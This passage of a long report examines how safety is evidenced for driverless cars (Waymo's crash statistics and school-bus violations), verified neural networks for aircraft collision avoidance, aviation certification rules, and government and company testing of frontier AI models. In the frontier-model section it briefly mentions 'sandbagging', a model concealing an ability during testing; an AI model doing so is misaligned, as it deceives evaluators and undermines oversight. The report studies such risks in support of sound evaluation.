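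A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec.

Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test, because they would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

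Showing an improvement takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar death rates apart. Suppose the cars are really 20% safer. Over n miles, human drivers would have rn deaths on average and the cars 0.8rn, a gap of 0.2rn. The cars' count also varies by chance, typically by about the square root of 0.8rn. For 95% confidence that the cars are better, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times that variation:

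0.2rn = 1.645 × √(0.8rn), so n ≈ 54 / r ≈ 5 billion miles

Over that distance, we would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with cars that are 20% safer. The same fleet would need about 225 years to drive it. Even then, cars that really are 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles. These totals apply only if the software stays the same throughout, but developers keep changing it.

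Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Some safety engineers think their calculation is based on the wrong premise, because it leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on an engineers' mailing list, describes later research on how much safe driving adds to the confidence a developer already had from careful design. This approach is closer to how engineers work, but strong claims remain hard to prove through road testing, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from something other than test driving.

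### What developers use instead

One substitute is to count less severe crashes, which are more common. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces RAND's figures for human drivers of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than the human rate. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal.

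This assumes that about the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers, which may not be true. A driverless car could avoid nearly every scrape in a car park and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a lorry lying across its lane.

Simulation lets a developer run dangerous situations thousands of times without risk. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Software that never drinks or speeds removes many of these crashes by design, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. Both results also depend on the simulated cars and people behaving like real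 ones. Because the crashes all come from human driving, this method cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

On a closed track, staff can test a real car with real brakes and send the same dummy pedestrian into its path again and again. The main assumption is that the test scenarios cover what the car will meet on public roads.

In a staged release, a company starts with a safety driver on board, then removes the driver in one easy district, then adds streets and cities. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reports in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in the first year to 20.9 million in 2024.

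Starting small limits the harm a bad system can do, but it also produces little evidence. If those first 74,000 miles had passed without a crash, they would have shown only that the crash rate was below about 40 per million miles, roughly ten times the human rate. The decision to move to the next stage therefore always rests partly on judgement. It also depends on a new city being similar enough to the old ones for the earlier miles to count. Waymo cites a later RAND simulation to support moving early. In that simulation, releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones.

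A safety case puts all this evidence into one argument. The main claim might be that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in Austin without a driver, on ordinary streets and in any weather except snow. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car will wait behind a school bus with flashing lights. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as track tests, simulated encounters or logs from supervised drives, and an explanation of why that evidence is enough. The author must also argue that the narrower claims together cover every serious hazard, which is usually the weakest step in the argument for a car on public roads.

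Waymo uses a safety case to justify release, and its standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk". It groups hazards by the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the service operates, and sets acceptance criteria before release. The crash statistics it publishes afterwards are a check on whether the argument was right.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost RAND's 275 million, but the cars drove those miles on public roads with paying passengers, using many versions of the software. The RAND figure also applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small to publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes yet, so it counts them together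 with serious injuries.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% of them that human drivers never report to the police. The company's own crashes come from the reports it must file with the federal government, and are counted regardless of fault.

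The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Some totals were calculated from the published differences by subtraction. The intervals come from a standard calculation on Waymo's counts. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Crash type | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
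|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury: vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury: front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Any injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Any injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. In the smaller IIHS sample, the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

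Waymo's own researchers developed these methods. The peer-reviewed article *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied them to the first 56.7 million miles. The review covered the method and the older data but not the latest figures. However, Waymo publishes the data files so that others can repeat the calculation.

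The IIHS study is more independent, but still relies on Waymo for the mileage. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The law requires driverless car companies to report far more minor bumps than human drivers do, so Teoh and two colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of 736 incidents. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, and the paper is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed. But the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, so the estimate is cautious.

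### Problems with the human benchmark

The size of the improvement depends a good deal on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. In Phoenix, the figures are 1.95 and 1.33. The correction for unreported crashes explains the Phoenix gap almost exactly, but only a small part of the San Francisco gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS covered the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs.

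Waymo's choice is reasonable for a taxi service that works mainly in the busy parts of town, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model. IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and Waymo reports 90% fewer, though the figures cover different years. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, IIHS found only 35% fewer there, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent rules on which crashes count as reportable. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but this figure is based on very few crashes.

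Another objection is that the average driver sets a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues themselves write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless car "safe". Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human fleet includes old cars without modern safety equipment, so much of the benefit might come from automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, provides some evidence against that. It found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models, barely less than the 92% reduction compared with human-driven cars of all ages. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that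 state.

Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, which lowers their injury rate regardless of how well they drive, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. But empty trips cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

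There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets where they have operated. This evidence does not cover motorways or snow, and it does not apply to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate without its mileage.

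Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that summary figures like Waymo's can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Such figures leave out problems like the company's trouble with school buses.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. By early December, the Austin school district had documented 19 such violations, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not appear in a table of injury crashes.

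The cars had detected the buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses, so it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way. The rules to stop for a school bus and to keep out of a bus's way each make sense alone, and a test of either would probably have gone well. The failure appeared when both applied at once. This is a lack of resilience, although Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week.

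Waymo updated the software by 17 November and then filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. But the violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

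In one of the later cases, on 12 January, the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers made the same mistake. Asking a person is meant to be the safe fallback, but here the assistant's wrong answer led to the violation, a failure that a test of the driving software alone would have missed.

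This failure was common enough to measure directly. If the cars meet 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at one in 1,000 encounters. The fleet meets thousands of stopped buses a week, so it could gather that evidence within a few weeks. A published count of encounters and violations would have tested the fix far better than the company's assurance did. But the encounters would not be fully independent, because a software flaw is present in every car that runs the software, and one unusual bus route can produce the same violation every morning.

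On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known violations had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### What the law requires

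Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard above that of the average driver. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The government planned to offer permits for pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

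A crash rate cannot easily show that a car meets the first of these aims, because mileage data on careful drivers is lacking. The alternative is to ask what a careful driver would have done in a particular situation. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The comparison is fair but covers only the moments after the child appeared. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school might already have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating how the cars behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limits there.

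The United Nations wrote a model of this kind into its Regulation 157, which has been in force since 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. For situations such as another car cutting in, the regulation describes a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes hard. The system has to avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. The rule is precise enough to test in simulation or on a track, but it covers only a few situations. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, due for a vote in June 2026, relies more on a safety case, backed by physical tests, monitoring after release and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

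American federal law has no comparable test. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well software drives. States can require permits, as California does. NHTSA mostly acts after release. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it can investigate defects and order recalls.

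Companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven, so the regulator can count crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate unless a company volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage reports for each location to be compulsory. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand, as they did, will become impossible as fleets grow. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he does not think the present data are good enough to monitor a large expansion.

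## Aircraft neural networks: what can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, unlike trials and test drives. Computers can now produce such proofs for small neural networks, using methods known as formal verification. The best-known networks checked this way are a set of experimental ones for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

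### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated in advance which advisory best balances the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. The table describes each encounter by seven values: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five possible advisories for each encounter, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

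The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. The final design used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost separation. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. In simulation they performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes an alternative, storing the table as a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions.

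The networks saved memory but made certification harder. A table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can check them all. A network also gives an answer for every point between the entries, where its output might be unexpected. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even 1.5 million independent encounters without a failure would only put the failure rate below about one in 500,000, with 95% confidence.

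In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that the networks never give certain kinds of bad advice, such as unnecessary turns or inconsistent advice within a region where one answer is right.

### Searching for a counterexample

A property must specify a range of inputs and a forbidden output. One property covers an intruder straight ahead of the drone and flying towards it. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on an almost opposite heading. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The forbidden output is one that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

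The program, also called Reluplex, then searches the range for an input that leads to the forbidden output. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running that input through the network. If it shows that no such input exists, the property is proven.

The search is difficult because of the units. Each one adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

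ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is either on and outputs its total, or off and outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so if it were known which units were on, the whole network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, could then quickly decide whether those equations allow the forbidden output. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2^300 combinations of on and off, a 91-digit number.

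Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, such as a unit with a total of 0 and an output of 0.5, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs to the same unit. It also tracks the lowest and highest total each unit could have. A unit whose total can't be negative must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, these limits determined whether each of the others was on or off.

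### An example with two units

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

A = max(0, x), B = max(0, −x), y = A + B

If x is a drone's drift to the right or left of its route, y is the size of the drift. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1, so any y above 1 is a forbidden output. The network has two units, each with two possible states, which gives four cases.

| A | B | Possible x | Output y | Highest y |
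|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case allows y to exceed 1, which proves the property for all the infinitely many values of x in the range. Suppose the property were instead that y never exceeds 0.5. The first case allows x = 0.7, which gives y = 0.7. This one counterexample refutes the property, so the search can stop without checking the other cases.

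### Results for ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on nearly all 45, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The head-on property held for all 42 networks they tested it on, and those proofs took less than eight hours in total. Checking a property about distant intruders took 50 hours for one network.

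Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. The researchers later judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" may score poorly when the drone is already turning, even if the intruder is distant. The property was at fault because its writer had not allowed for this bias.

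The remaining counterexample revealed a real error in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict", contrary to the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They would then have to prove its other properties again.

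### Local robustness

Some properties, such as local robustness, can be checked without knowing the right answer. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it makes the same decision for every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each of its numbers. Without this property, a slight sensor error or deliberate manipulation could change the decision from "strong left" to "clear of conflict".

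Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. At one input, they proved that no change of up to δ = 0.025 would alter the network's decision, but found a change within 0.05 that did. At another, they proved that the decision was stable even for δ = 0.1. That proof took four hours, while the proof for δ = 0.01 at the same input took six seconds. Larger ranges take longer to check because more units can switch between on and off.

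A robust decision can still be wrong, and the proof covers only inputs close to the chosen one. To prove robustness for all inputs at once, the program has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units. In 2017 this worked only for small networks.

### Reaching larger networks

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Methods developed since then are fast on many practical problems but still slow in the worst cases.

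Most of these methods calculate bounds. They start with the range of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, how low and how high each unit could go. If even the highest possible output is acceptable, the property is proven without searching through cases. However, simple bounds are too pessimistic. In the example above, A and B can each reach 1, so the simple upper bound on their sum is 2. The sum never reaches 2, because A and B depend on the same x and cannot both be large.

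Splitting the range at 0 solves this. When x is between 0 and 1, B is zero and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, A is zero and y is again at most 1. Splitting a problem until the bounds on every part are tight enough is called branch and bound.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, A never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and B never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

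y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, and the property is proven in one step.

The program alpha-beta-CROWN combines both ideas. It draws lines of this kind around every unit, adjusts them to tighten the final bound, and splits units into on and off cases where the bound is still too loose. It came first among 13 tools in the latest annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

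The largest network described there, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (learned weights), roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Difficulty also depends on the property being checked. For this classifier, some properties let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 pixel values change. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify. The contest's two image transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The properties checked for them let each pixel value change by just 1/255.

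The contest scores measure how each tool did relative to the best one, not the share of problems it solved. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the totals so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100, however many problems it left unsolved. Several sets also leave out cases that a basic bound can prove. Even the share of problems solved would therefore reflect performance on deliberately hard problems, and would be little evidence of how many networks in ordinary use could be verified.

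The contest has also had to deal with rounding. The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and two programs can get slightly different outputs from the same network. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated range, but still tolerated tiny differences in the output. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee a correct result.

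### What a proof leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In the head-on property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a drone that immediately began a strong turn would move only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft were at the same height, the correct advice would probably come too late. The proof shows that the networks won't advise "clear of conflict" at that moment, but avoiding the collision depends on what they advised earlier.

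Each property covers a single decision, but a real encounter involves a sequence of decisions, during which the intruder may turn and the system may switch networks. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of the table version to check that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

A proof also does not show that the inputs are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports an intruder at 16,000 feet when the intruder is at 1,600, the network may give the right answer for 16,000 feet, and every proven property will still hold.

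ACAS Xu is also unusually well suited to mathematical proof, because its inputs are a few physical quantities and the table supplies a reference answer. A camera system that detects runways has neither advantage, so the evidence for such systems has to come largely from the data and how developers used it.

### Learning assurance

Aviation standards for conventional software call for tracing the code to written requirements and measuring how much of it the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these methods fail for neural networks. A network's weights don't correspond to particular requirements, and a single test can exercise every unit, so full coverage is almost no evidence of thorough testing.

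The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which is all the planned steps by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on inputs it has not seen before, and withstand small disturbances.

The developer first defines the operating range, known as the operational design domain. For a runway camera, this might specify the altitudes, light and weather in which the system will work. The data must then be complete and representative over that range. Complete data cover every part of it, including rare combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. MLEAP, an EASA research project, tested methods for checking both qualities and for handling such corner cases.

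EASA also expects developers to check the accuracy of labels, measure performance on independent data, and quantify how much worse the model might perform on new inputs. They must document how they produced each version of the model and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. The agency is exploring formal verification as one acceptable form of evidence.

For now, EASA will accept machine learning only in software and equipment graded C or below, on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The model must also have finished learning before it enters service. A collision-avoidance network would probably need a higher grade than C, because wrong advice could cause a collision. If so, even a full set of proofs like those for ACAS Xu would not be enough to get it approved.

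### Rules and standards in late 2026

These expectations are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, but the agency had not responded to the comments by September, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent.

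The technical standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing it jointly since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first edition has limits similar to EASA's, stopping at grade C and excluding models that learn in service. It also leaves out security, which the committee is covering in a separate report.

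The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets existing rules. The network has grade D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA thinks the joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure, for example, the model's expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly.

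The ACAS Xu results support the FAA's concern, because tests of a finished network revealed that it disagreed with the table. But those tests were possible because the table supplied the right answers. Without such a reference, a measured error rate is only as reliable as the test data, and a regulator needs records of the development process to judge whether those data were accurate, complete and independent of the training data.

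## General-purpose models: government tests, company tests and faulty test sets

The sepsis alarm, the driverless car and the collision-avoidance networks each had one job, and testers could check how well they did it. People can use a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many tasks its maker never specified. One customer may ask it to draft a will and the next to repair a website.

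The testers of the supermarket's fruit scale could photograph its 120 products in the proportions that shoppers buy them, but nobody can list a chatbot's uses and their proportions. A developer could take test questions from past conversations, but people find new uses for a more capable model, and old conversations contain few examples of them. If testers don't know the mix of uses, they cannot apply the rule of three to a run of trials without failures to get an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

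Leaving testing to the companies that build products on the model would deal reasonably well with ordinary mistakes, but it would miss the most serious kinds of misuse. It suits the British preference for regulating each use separately. A firm that sells a will-writing service knows the service's purpose and can check the wills. But no legitimate firm sells a service that helps strangers break into hospital computers, so no seller will test how good the model is at it.

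### What testers look for instead

Testers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, ask narrower questions. They check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as attack a computer network or help make a chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards stop people who want that kind of help. They also check whether the model follows its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it.

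Each question matches an argument that a developer might put in a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A developer whose model clearly lacks the ability needs only the first argument. As models improve, that argument fails more often, and developers have to rely on the other two.

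One success in a test of ability proves that the model can do the task, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a better-worded request or better tools might have worked. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can from the model. Because a refusal would hide the model's ability, developers often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some researchers also worry about "sandbagging", in which a model conceals an ability during a test.

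Tests of safeguards are security tests, so a low failure rate in ordinary conversations is weak evidence that the safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks. A good result holds only until someone finds a new way around them.

Whether a model keeps to its instructions is easier to express as a rate. Testers give the model a task with stated limits, run the task many times and count how often the model exceeds the limits. The rate is useful only if the model behaves the same way after deployment as in the test.

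### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers do most of this testing themselves. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Ideally, a framework sets if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company pauses development or release.

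Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. If a company promises to release a model only when the remaining risk is "acceptable", no test result can show that it broke the promise. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so the standard could fall for all of them at once. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

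These scores measure what companies wrote down in 2025, not what they did, and awarding them involved judgement. A company may well test more carefully than its framework requires, but outsiders cannot hold it to a practice it never committed to.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda agreeing to give it access to their models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations,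 including some of unreleased models.

CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says that all the major American frontier developers are taking part, although Meta is not among the five participants. It adds that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

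There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of how a model designed an attack could help an attacker, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. But the public can learn very little from the figure of 40 evaluations, which NIST announced without results or pass marks. NIST also described any changes companies make to their products after an evaluation as voluntary.

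In August 2026 the White House completed a second American scheme, a framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June. It covers only cybersecurity, and the government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models. It examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but its access to American models narrowed in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, and AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their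 newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed this the next day. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

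This episode shows how fragile voluntary testing is. AISI had the staff, the money and a working relationship with both companies, but a request from a foreign government was enough to interrupt its work, and Britain had no legal right to insist that the testing continue.

### Voluntary tests and binding duties

The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Penalty for refusing or breaking the rules |
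|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (US) | Voluntary | None |
| Cybersecurity testing framework (US) | Voluntary | None |
| AISI testing (UK) | Voluntary | None |
| AI Act (EU) | Binding | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB-53 (California) | Binding | Up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Standards (Australia) | Proposed | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

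The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Makers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, though some open-source models are exempt from parts of this. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of these models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

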